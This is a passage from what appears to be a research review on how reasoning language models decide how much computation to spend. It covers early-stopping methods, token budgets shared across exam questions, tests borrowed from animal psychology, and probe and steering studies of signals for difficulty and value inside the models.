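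That success did not carry over to a broader set of models and tasks. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on eight benchmarks and found no method that was consistently best. DEER lowered accuracy on mathematics and science from 82.4% to 77.3% for gpt-oss-20b and from 80.2% to 68.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. The two audits do not contradict each other, because Nguyen and colleagues used DEER's default settings, whereas Mo and colleagues tuned the threshold to their problems. The results suggest that confidence can work well after tuning but that developers can't rely on one threshold everywhere.

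Checking confidence may also use more computation than it saves. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) included DEER's trial answers in its token count. On graduate-level science questions, DEER used more than four times as many tokens as full traces from an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which answered only about half of the questions correctly. Min and colleagues' own method also checks for repetition, which gives some information about progress that confidence doesn't. It asks for trial answers only after a detector finds that the latest reasoning step repeats an earlier one, and it stops only if those answers are both confident and stable. Across five models and five benchmarks, it saved 26.2% of tokens on average without reducing average accuracy.

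Some confidence scores may work because they track a simpler cue, the length of the reasoning trace. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) examines DeepConf, which samples many traces, discards or stops those whose confidence dips too low, and takes a vote among the rest. It scores each trace by its lowest average confidence over any 2,048-token stretch. On MATH-500, a right trace had a better score than a wrong one for the same problem 58.5% of the time. The shorter trace was the right one 71.5% of the time, and after adjusting for length, the confidence score was no better than chance. A longer trace has more opportunities for a dip, so its lowest average tends to be lower. Only 31 MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and Mallappa tested just one small model, so larger models might give different results.

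A learned stopping policy may not use the right features. Nagle and colleagues report that TERMINATOR offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and length in 14 of 16 model-benchmark combinations. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained it for R1-Qwen3-8B, accuracy on mathematics and science was 28.6%, compared with 74.9% for full traces and 29.7% for no reasoning. They trained it only on mathematics, which may explain part of the failure.

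Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a rule that uses hindsight to pick the smallest budget that gave a right answer to each question. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science, this rule reached 89.4%, seven points above full traces, with fewer tokens. A rule without hindsight could not gain all seven points, because choosing among several random attempts after seeing the correct answer also counts lucky guesses as successes.

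Mo and colleagues summarize another comparison, by Dong, Qin and Shah, in which the best kind of stopping rule depended on the task. Learned policies did best on mathematics with open-ended answers, and calibrated confidence or entropy thresholds did best on multiple-choice questions. On the hardest benchmarks, no rule could stop aggressively and keep the loss of correct answers within the study's limit.

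## How budgeting responds when prices, stakes and competing questions change

Changing the price of computation without retraining the network should distinguish mechanisms that behave alike at a fixed price. As the 200-token example showed, only a network that compares values, or one trained with the price as an input, should adjust as soon as it receives the new price.

Changing the stake (how much a correct answer is worth) tests the same thing. In that example, the model should stop at λ = 0.0003 because the step gains 0.05 and costs 0.06. If a correct answer were worth 2 instead of 1, the gain would be 0.10 and the net value +0.04, so the model should continue. For a single question, doubling the stake has the same effect on the best choice as halving the price, because only their ratio matters. A network that responds to the price but ignores the stake is probably following a learned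 cue instead of weighing gain against cost.

The test also has to use a token penalty, or a combination of penalty and stake, that never came up in training, because a model trained with several penalties, as Inkling was, may have learned what to do at each.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use this kind of test to find out whether an animal is acting to get a reward or out of habit. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then made some of the rats dislike the pellets by following them with an injection that caused nausea. These rats pressed less when they were returned to the lever. The lever no longer produced pellets, so the rats could not have learned from pressing it that the reward had become unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the pellets'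 new value.

Long training could remove this flexibility. In 1982, Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the pellets were devalued, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual.

Keeping a network's weights fixed while the price changes is equivalent to withholding the pellets. Researchers also need to check that the network detects the new price, just as psychologists check that the animal no longer wants the food.

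A network can fail the test and still make comparisons. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that habits rest on values stored from past experience. On their account, a habitual rat may still choose the option with the higher stored value, but that value is out of date. A deep Q-network trained at one price would fail for the same reason, because its estimates already subtract the old price. The test therefore detects comparisons that use the current price or stake, which is the flexibility that defenders of explicit metareasoning claim for it.

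### Two questions and one budget

Competition between questions also changes the price of computation. Suppose a model has 3,000 tokens for two questions, each worth 1 point. The first, second and third thousand tokens spent on question 1 raise the chance of solving it by 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. For question 2, the increases are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The table gives the expected points for each way of dividing the tokens.

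| Tokens for question 1 | Tokens for question 2 | Equal stakes | Question 1 worth double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With equal stakes, the model should leave question 1 after 1,000 tokens, because the next 1,000 would add 0.20 there but 0.25 on question 2. A model that finishes question 1 first uses the whole budget and scores 0.75 instead of 1.05. If question 1 is worth double, its second 1,000 tokens add 0.40, and the best split becomes 2,000 tokens on question 1 and 1,000 on question 2.

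A model can find these splits without comparing the two questions if tokens have the same price on both. Suppose every thousand tokens costs 0.22 points, and the model treats each question as if it were the only one. On question 1, the first thousand tokens add 0.50 points, which is more than they cost, but the second thousand add only 0.20. On question 2, the first and second thousand add 0.30 and 0.25 points, which is enough, but the third thousand add too little. The model therefore spends 1,000 tokens on question 1 and 2,000 on question 2, which is the best split. Any price between 0.20 and 0.25 would give the same result.

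The comparison between questions now happens when the price is chosen. If question 1 becomes worth double, at a price of 0.22 the model would use 2,000 tokens on each question, for a total of 4,000. The price has to rise to somewhere between 0.25 and 0.30 to bring the total back to 3,000, and a person or some part of the system has to find that new price.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system on this principle to decide how many answers a model samples for each question (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) before taking the most common one. They collected 48 responses to each of 200 competition problems to measure how accurate the model was with each number of samples. They then searched for the price at which the best choices added up to the target budget. For DeepSeek-V3, the price was 0.057 per sample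 for a target of 1.5 samples per question, and 0.008 for a target of 3.

A single price cannot always match a budget exactly. If two questions are identical and the budget covers extra samples for only one, any price gives extra samples to both or neither. With a smaller Qwen model and a target of 3 samples, the closest price gave an average of 2.835. Zhai and colleagues close such gaps by randomly mixing the allocations from two neighbouring prices.

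The accuracies are unknown for a new question, so a small trained classifier predicts the best number of samples from 16 features, such as the question's length and a rough estimate of the model's uncertainty. With a target of 3 samples, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.5% using the classifier. It scored 53.4% when the numbers of samples were random and 58.6% when the system used the measured accuracies. Most of the extra samples went to questions of medium difficulty, while easy and hopeless ones usually got a single sample.

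These scores may include questions that the classifier trained on. It matched the best choice on 91% to 99% of questions in the main results, but on only 82% in a separate comparison that used ten random splits of the data. The classifier is a compiled policy that doesn't receive the price as an input, so a new budget requires a new price, new labels and a new classifier. Training one takes less than a second, so recompiling can be a practical substitute for flexibility when a developer knows the budget has changed.

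### Exams with visible point values

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models can divide a token budget among questions on their own. Each model received a mathematics exam of 5, 10 or 20 questions, the number of points each question was worth, and one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. After its reasoning ended, a separate request collected the answers, whose tokens did not count towards the limit.

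There were 50 exams of each length, and the same questions were reused under different conditions. In some versions, every question was worth 10 points. In others, each was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, or harder questions were worth more, or easier ones were. The questions came in random order, easiest first or hardest first. The seven models were two small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4.

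Fan and colleagues measured effort by counting the tokens between one question label and the next in the reasoning trace. The table gives the average rank correlation between a question's token count and three of its features. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the feature predicts the ranking perfectly, and 0 means no relation. The correlation for position is adjusted for difficulty, and the one for difficulty is adjusted for position.

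| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| More points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Position mattered most, with an average correlation of −0.34. The models mostly answered the questions in the order they appeared and had few tokens left for the later ones. Part of this correlation is mechanical, since a model that works in order and runs out of tokens will always neglect the end of the exam. But failing to save any tokens for the end is the same mistake as in the two-question example.

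A question's point value had almost no effect on how much effort the models spent on it. With 20 questions, the correlation between points and effort was 0.17 to 0.23 for the three Qwen3 models and about zero for both DeepSeek-V4 models. The effect of difficulty also weakened as exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that models react to difficulty once they start a question and don't plan for it. If so, the models were responding to a difficulty cue that happens to be useful when each question has its own budget.

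A low correlation with points isn't necessarily a mistake, because a valuable question may be quick to solve or impossible. Fan and colleagues therefore also ranked the questions by points per token, using a separate attempt in which the model had up to 40,960 tokens for each question. Questions it got wrong in that attempt scored zero. On 10-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, 59% of the questions that a model seriously worked on were among the best by this ranking, the share expected by chance, while 76% were among the earliest. About 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the model had got wrong in the separate attempt. One attempt is a noisy measure of what a question requires, but a model that tended at all to favor questions with more points per token should still have beaten chance.

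Telling the models to plan made them work on more questions but didn't make them more selective. On 20-question exams, the five models other than DeepSeek-V4 seriously worked on 40% of the questions without a planning instruction and 54% with one. The correlation between their effort and the points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. They also kept roughly to the printed order.

The most direct test of changed stakes varied the value and order of the same questions. When the easier questions were worth more, a model should have done them first wherever they appeared. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro still worked mostly from the top of the page when the hardest and least valuable questions came first, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easiest came first. Most of the other models lost little, although their scores were lower to begin with.

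Splitting the tokens equally between questions would often have worked better. Fan and colleagues also gave the models each question separately, with an equal share of the tokens. On 20-question exams, all seven models did worse when they divided the budget themselves, by an average of 5 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from distraction, since a model given one question at a time doesn't see the other 19. On 5-question exams, the shared budget was slightly better on average. The models behaved much the same way on a smaller set of exams about computer code, where the correlation between a question's points and the effort spent on it was about 0.02.

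### Plans made in advance

A model working through a long exam must both keep track of its tokens and decide how to use them. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, separated these tasks by asking for a complete plan before any work began. They gave 20 models groups of about 30 questions in mathematics, science, coding and other expert subjects. Each model had to list the questions it would attempt, their order and the number of tokens for each. Its total budget was half the tokens it had used to answer the same questions one at a time.

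Al Nazi and Roy Dipta used the recorded answers and token counts to calculate what each plan would have earned, without running the plans. On their scale, 0 is the result of attempting the questions in random order, and 1 is the best result possible with advance knowledge of which questions the model would get right and how many tokens each would take. The average score was 0.10 when the token allotments were advisory, so that only the choice and order of questions counted, and −0.60 when the allotments were binding.

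The second figure depends on a strict rule. If a question took 3,000 tokens in the recorded attempt and the plan allotted 2,900, the model used up the 2,900 tokens and earned nothing. A model actually working with 2,900 tokens might have written a shorter solution. The models were also asked to estimate the tokens required, without being warned that falling slightly short would forfeit the question. Even so, they estimated their own token needs poorly. Giving each chosen question an equal share of the same budget closed 57% of the gap between the two figures. Plans usually scored below zero even when the model had already solved every question.

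The advisory score of 0.10 counts more against the idea that these models already compare values well, because it doesn't depend on exact token estimates. To beat random order by a wide margin, a model mainly has to recognize which questions it can solve with few tokens. But every question was worth one point, so the result doesn't show how the models respond to stakes.

### Training on a shared budget

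These models had no special training for shared budgets, and such training might produce the missing sensitivity. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of three mathematics problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for each set. The problems came from school mathematics, MATH and AIME, and the model had to work through them in the order given.

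Before each problem, the model writes one of four levels. Three are for predicted solution lengths of fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, and more than 512, and the fourth means that the model will skip the problem. Zhao and colleagues first trained the model on its own correct solutions, labelled with their actual lengths, and on problems it kept failing, labelled as ones to skip. They then used reinforcement learning on whole test papers. The model earned a point for a problem only if its answer was correct and the solution's length matched the predicted level.

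The table gives the average score out of 3 on papers that put harder problems first. The version without cost levels went through the same two stages of training but was rewarded only for correct answers.

| Version of the model | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Trained without cost levels | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Trained with cost levels | 1.12 | 0.93 |

The version without cost levels did slightly better at the trained budget, but the version that predicts its costs did much better at half that budget, which neither was trained on. Defenders of explicit metareasoning would hope for this pattern, in which estimates add little under familiar conditions and a lot when conditions change.

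The model with cost levels seems not to have adjusted much when the budget fell from 1,024 to 512 tokens. Its accuracy went from 10% to 11% on the first problem and from 41% to 39% on the second. Only its accuracy on the third changed substantially, from 61% to 43%. A model that worked the same way at both budgets and sometimes ran out of tokens before the end would produce these figures. The model tends to skip the hardest problem and write short solutions, which is useful at either budget. It could therefore do well at the smaller one without making different trade-offs.

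Raising the number of tokens from 1,024 to 4,096 made little difference either, with the model's share of the available points going from about 37.3% to 37.7%. The extra tokens may have been useless to such a small model, or the model may have kept skipping problems it now had enough tokens to attempt.

Zhao and colleagues also report scores that give 3 points for an AIME problem, 2 for a MATH problem and 1 for a school mathematics problem. They calculated these by rescoring answers the model had already given without being told about the points. So although the training taught the model to use a small budget better, nobody has shown that it taught the model to respond to stakes.

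### Whether varied training favours comparison

The models' failures on Fan and colleagues' exams do not show what good budgeting requires, because a network could fail either by having no values to compare or by estimating them poorly. The failures are better evidence about current training. Developers mostly train reasoning models on one question at a time, and these results are what one would expect if that training had produced policies suited to single questions.

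Training under many different prices and stakes might also produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, gives a general reason to expect this. If a network faces very varied tasks, training would have to find a good response to each of them, whereas one search procedure could work out the responses as they are needed. The search procedure is more compact than a long list of responses, so training that favours simple solutions should tend to find it.

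The argument applies neatly to budgeting. With ten prices and ten stakes, there are 100 combinations, and a network with a separate response for each would need 100 responses to every state. A network that estimates the gain from the next step needs only one rule, which is to continue if

stake × gain > λ × tokens in the step

This assumes that no later step matters. The gain can be estimated from features of the state, as VOC was in BMPS, so the rule takes little computation at run time.

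A learned policy doesn't need a separate response for each case, because a network that receives the price as an input can interpolate between the prices it has seen. Suppose it has learned to continue with a 200-token step at λ = 0.0001 and to stop at 0.0003, and it places the switch halfway, at 0.0002. If the break-even price is 0.00025, the network stops too early at prices between 0.0002 and 0.00025. The loss is largest at 0.0002, where stopping gives up a benefit of 0.05 to avoid a token penalty of 0.04, a net loss of 0.01. Mistakes near the break-even price are always small because the benefit and the penalty are nearly equal there.

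Interpolation is less reliable when price and stake change together. Doubling the stake raises the break-even price from 0.00025 to 0.0005 for the step that gains 0.05, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0002 for a 200-token step that gains 0.02. A network that had learned to allow an extra 0.00025 whenever the stake doubled would continue with the second step at any price up to 0.00035. At 0.0003, it would lose 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. To avoid such mistakes in general, the network has to learn that a higher stake matters more when the gain is larger, which is close to learning the rule above.

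The compactness argument is somewhat persuasive for a single question, because estimating the gain from more computation and comparing it with the price may be the simplest way to choose correctly at every price and stake. But training doesn't select strictly for the shortest description, and a large network has room for many partial rules that together approximate the correct choices well enough. A penalty on tokens doesn't determine which of these the network learns, since the penalty for a pass through the network is the same whether or not that pass includes a comparison.

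When questions compete for tokens, compactness favours using the common price over searching through the possible splits. There are about 69 billion ways to divide 20,000 tokens among 20 questions in blocks of 1,000, too many for any network to store a response to each. With a suitable price, a network can instead decide separately for each question when to stop, and it might learn to guess that price from how many tokens and questions remain. Varied training could therefore teach a network to estimate what each step is worth without teaching it to compare whole plans.

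An experiment could test this directly by training a network on some combinations of price and stake and testing it on others. A network that estimates gains should choose well on the new combinations, and one that relies on separate adjustments for price and stake should make errors like the 0.02 loss above. Fan and colleagues varied the stakes but did not train the models. Zhao and colleagues trained a model at one budget and tested it at others, but gave it no signal that some questions were worth more.

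## What has been found inside reasoning models

A model that ignores the point values on an exam may have a poor estimate of what more reasoning is worth, or no estimate at all, and its behaviour alone cannot show which. Researchers therefore also examine its activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. They train probes, which are small models that predict a quantity, such as a problem's difficulty, from the activations. They also use steering, which adds a vector to the activations, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

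### What would count as a value signal

A network that uses explicit metareasoning should contain a signal for the expected gain from further computation. Researchers would have to distinguish this signal from others that usually accompany it, such as a signal for difficulty. In the earlier example, 1,000 more tokens gain 0.01 on the easy problem, 0.30 on the moderately hard one and 0.01 on the hopeless one. A difficulty signal would be strongest on the hopeless problem, while a gain signal would be strongest on the moderately hard one. On a test with no hopeless problems, the two signals would rise together, and a probe trained on one would seem to detect the other.

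The signal would also have to affect when the model stops, so artificially raising it should make the model continue for longer. Finally, the model would have to compare the signal with the penalty for further computation. In the 200-token example, the higher penalty changes the best choice but not the gain. If the signal fell when the penalty rose, it could simply be the model's preference for continuing. Any trained policy has such a preference, and in some kinds of training it matches the net value of continuing even if the network never makes that comparison.

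### Trace length before the first token

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model's activations predict the length of its reasoning trace before the model starts writing it. They gave competition problems from the MATH dataset to models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the marker that opens the trace. They used a linear probe, which predicts length from a weighted sum of the activations, and its predictions reached correlations above 0.8 with the actual length. Deeper layers gave better predictions.

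They then looked for what changes inside the model as problems get harder. For each of MATH's five difficulty levels, they averaged the activations, then subtracted the Level 1 average from each of the other four. In the best layer, the four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Subtracting the same average from all four would by itself give a similarity of only about 0.5 if the levels were otherwise unrelated. The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models used at each level.

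Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations lengthened the trace and subtracting it shortened the trace, but the length of the final answer did not change. The vector seems to act largely by changing the probability of the marker that closes the trace. Subtracting the vector raised that probability and adding it lowered it, while the probabilities of randomly chosen tokens changed much less. Shortening the trace generally lowered accuracy. Adding a moderate multiple of the vector raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.4% to 55.0% on AIME problems and from 92.2% to 92.7% on MATH-500.

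Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan how much to reason. Their results show that something related to length is present at the start, and that changing it changes when the model stops. But they built the vector by comparing hard problems with easy ones, so a difficulty cue would produce the same results. An estimate of the gain from more reasoning could too, because these models solve most MATH problems and more reasoning often helps on the hard ones. The data contain too few problems that the models can't solve even with more reasoning to separate these two explanations.

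Two of their other findings fit a cue better than an estimate of the value of further reasoning. On Level 1 problems and a general-knowledge test, steering removed many tokens without reducing accuracy. A model that estimated this value well and gave any weight to saving tokens would have stopped earlier without steering. The probe also predicted longer traces for questions that the researchers had altered to provoke needless reasoning. An inaccurate value estimate could lead to both mistakes, but they are what we would expect if the model relied on how demanding a prompt looks.

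Most of these models learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, with no per-token penalty. Their training therefore put little pressure on them to weigh the gain from further reasoning against the computation it uses. If no such comparison were found in them, that would be only weak evidence about a network trained to budget its computation.

### Other ways to change the length

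In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) compared activations from reasoning traces of more than 1,000 tokens with those from traces of fewer than 100. Steering along the difference changed how long three models reasoned. They traced much of the tendency to reason briefly to about 2% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Editing those heads changed 0.1% of the model's parameters and raised overall accuracy on several mathematics tests by 2.4%.

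Pushing models towards longer reasoning improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 10% and reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's by about the same amount. The direction evidently controls how long a model reasons whether or not the extra reasoning is useful. This control might depend on an estimate of how much further reasoning would help, but it might also depend on a cue about the problem's difficulty or a habit of writing in a certain style.

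The first word of a reasoning trace can change its length several times over. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) noticed that the shortest traces often began with "To" and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing traces to begin with "To" cut the number of tokens by a factor of 5.4 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.3 in a 32-billion-parameter model. On the harder tests, the models kept only 60% and 68% of their usual accuracy.

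The questions were the same, and the models could have continued until they reached a better answer. A network that kept re-estimating the gain from another step should have done so after a terse opening. These models often stopped when more reasoning would have helped, so if they had such an estimate, it did not correct the effect of the first word. The result also shows why steering the length is weak evidence for a value signal, since many interventions can make a model write more, including ones unrelated to the value of the extra text.

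### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

A question that is hard for people can be easy for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of difficulty using about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Each problem has a difficulty score based on how students performed. The researchers had each model answer every problem several times to measure its success rate, then trained probes on the activations just before the model began to write.

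The table gives rank correlations between each prediction and the measured value. The word-based predictor sees only which words the question contains.

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words | Model's success rate, probe | Model's success rate, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
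| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

How difficult a problem is for humans was much easier to predict than the model's own chance of solving it, and much of that difficulty was apparent from the problem's wording. Part of the gap may come from how the two were measured. The human scores come from many students, while the GPT-OSS success rates come from only five attempts per problem. The model also solves most problems at high effort, which leaves less variation to predict.

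Lugoloobi and colleagues report that GPT-OSS wrote longer traces on problems that people find harder, even when it could solve them reliably. This relationship strengthened at higher reasoning effort. They conclude that trace length follows human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failure, although traces were also longer where the model failed more often.

The simplest view predicts these results. The activations contain a strong difficulty signal, and trace length rises with it. The signal is just as strong in the two Qwen models, which do not write long traces as GPT-OSS does, so networks probably acquire it whether or not they learn to budget. An amortized policy could use the same signal, since questions that look harder will often have needed longer traces during training.

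The finding fits the explicit view less well but does not refute it. A model may solve a problem reliably only because it reasons at length. If its chance of success is 0.20 with little reasoning and 0.95 with a lot, the extra reasoning adds 0.75, which justifies a long trace even though the model rarely fails. Testing for this would require comparing trace length with the improvement in success from low effort to high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead compared trace length with success at each effort level separately.

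They also built a system that does weigh success against cost, but outside the models. For each question, a router chooses among five options, three of which are GPT-OSS at different effort levels. It picks the option with the highest value of

predicted success − λ × expected cost

where the predicted success comes from the probes and the cost is on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose low effort has a predicted success of 0.70 and a cost of 0.1, while high effort has 0.90 and 0.8. At λ = 0.2, the values are 0.68 and 0.74, so the router chooses high effort. At λ = 0.4, they are 0.66 and 0.58, so it chooses low effort.

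On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort at about 70% lower cost. The activations therefore contain enough information for useful explicit metareasoning. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each option and wrote the comparison themselves, so the router's success does not show that any of the models compares the options itself.

### Signals during the trace

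A decision to stop can also use what the model has written so far. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* concludes that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens contain implicit information about when to stop. In one example, a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. The paper's search method extends several traces at once and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84% with 3,419 tokens per response under ordinary sampling. With a search over four traces, it scored 92% with about 2,600 tokens in the chosen response.

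In the traces that the search kept, the closing marker tended to be the top candidate as soon as it became a serious option. Good short traces are therefore available, and the model's own probabilities can be used to identify them. But this does not show that a model writing a single trace estimates what the next step would gain, because the search ranks alternative traces that the model would not normally have available. Extending four traces at once also takes more computation than it saves.

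Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations indicate how far it has progressed through a reasoning trace. They divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained probes to predict which part a token came from. The best probe was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 21.2% on traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which it had not seen in training.

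A progress signal could be used to estimate the cost of further reasoning. If a model has written 3,000 tokens and is 75% of the way through, it has about 1,000 left, which would cost 0.10 at λ = 0.0001. The signal does not measure the gain from continuing, because a model can be 75% of the way to a wrong answer. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the probe may partly reflect a token's position and the usual length of a trace.

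In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes to predict, from only the first few tokens of reasoning, whether Qwen3-8B would solve a problem. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen success had an 84% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%. David interprets the result as an early internal assessment of success.

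His figures already suggest a simpler explanation. Half of his problems were easy and half were hard, and when each half was scored separately, the AUROC fell to 0.77 for the easy problems and 0.72 for the hard ones. He also capped solutions at 512 tokens, so a solution had to be short as well as correct to count as a success.

### How difficulty can look like self-assessment

A probe can predict success well without detecting anything about the attempt in progress. Suppose a model solves problem A 90% of the time and problem B 10% of the time, with equally many attempts at each. A probe that only identifies the problem gives every attempt at A the same high score and every attempt at B the same low one. If we pick one success and one failure at random, the success comes from A and the failure from B with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Both come from the same problem with probability 0.18,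 and those ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether this explains results like David's. Bulut used a public collection of 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts at each by a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Across different problems, a probe similar to David's had an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens. Bulut then compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The AUROC fell to 0.496 and stayed at chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

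He also tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts success. For each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, he predicted the result from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace or the activations.

There may still be some information about individual attempts. Bulut trained a probe specifically to compare attempts at the same problem, and it reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems with few failures, and in two of these the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones. He studied early tokens and a small model, so a stronger signal could appear later in a trace, once the model has a draft answer.

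The probes that Sheng and Lugoloobi used read activations before the first token, when every attempt at a question has the same activations. Comparing attempts at the same question therefore cannot show whether the probes detect difficulty or the gain from more reasoning. To separate the two at that stage, researchers have to compare questions that are equally hard but benefit differently from more reasoning.

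A probe can also pick up the format of a task instead of the reasoning it is meant to detect. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to tell whether a model was reasoning deductively, inductively or abductively, and it was right every time. But each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset, so the probe could have been recognizing the dataset. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that their measures of format could predict, accuracy fell to chance.

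The paper's title goes further than this test can support. The dataset and the kind of reasoning coincided exactly, so removing one also removed the other, and the data cannot show which of them the probe detected. The steering experiment used random pushes to the activations as a control. Pushes of the same size towards another kind of reasoning did not have a significantly different effect.

Trace length can also distort results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tracked activations from token to token and measured how directly they travel from their starting point to their end point. After adjusting for length, they found that harder problems had more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. Without the adjustment, harder problems seemed to have less direct paths, because they produce longer traces and longer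 paths are less direct for purely mathematical reasons. A study of value signals that ignored length could also get the sign of a relationship wrong.

### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty for much longer. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change over time. Researchers use a learning model to estimate each action's value on every trial, then look for neurons that fire more or less as that value changes. Many studies reported such neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions.

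Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that each of these studies had at least one of two problems. One is slow drift. An action's value changes gradually as the animal learns, and a neuron's firing rate may also change gradually for unrelated reasons. Two such quantities will often seem correlated over a few hundred trials, because neighbouring trials are not independent. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed previously identified neurons with a method that avoids this problem and did not detect action values.

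The experiments also could not separate action values from related variables, such as the animal's preference between the actions. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the values of the two actions, and suppose they vary independently with equal variance. A neuron that tracks only the preference, Q₁ − Q₂, will have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with Q₁. A researcher could easily mistake it for a neuron that encodes Q₁, even if the brain had learned the preference directly and stored neither value.

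Both problems apply to reasoning models. As a trace goes on, confidence tends to rise and fewer tokens remain, so almost anything that changes gradually will correlate with the gain from continuing. A trace of 5,000 tokens is much closer to one observation than to 5,000. The second problem matters even more here because it concerns the difference between explicit and amortized metareasoning. A policy's preference for continuing will correlate with the value of continuing, whether or not the network estimated that value.

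After the critique, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed recordings from several brain areas using tests that allow for slow drift. They concluded that drift could not explain all the value signals, although these were mixed with signals for other decision variables. The more recent *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to produce action-value signals in some striatal neurons.

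An older experiment shows how to separate variables that are normally correlated. In *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013) tested whether neurons in the ventral striatum responded to the value of a reward or to a rat's motivation to get it. They varied the size of the reward for a correct response and, independently, the threat of punishment for an error. A large reward and a threat both motivate a rat, but only the reward makes the outcome more valuable. The researchers found that separate groups of neurons encoded value and motivation.

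### A network that paces before it acts

The clearest view inside a network that has learned to take extra time comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad move can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure. The network solved more levels when they let it run for a few extra steps before its first move.

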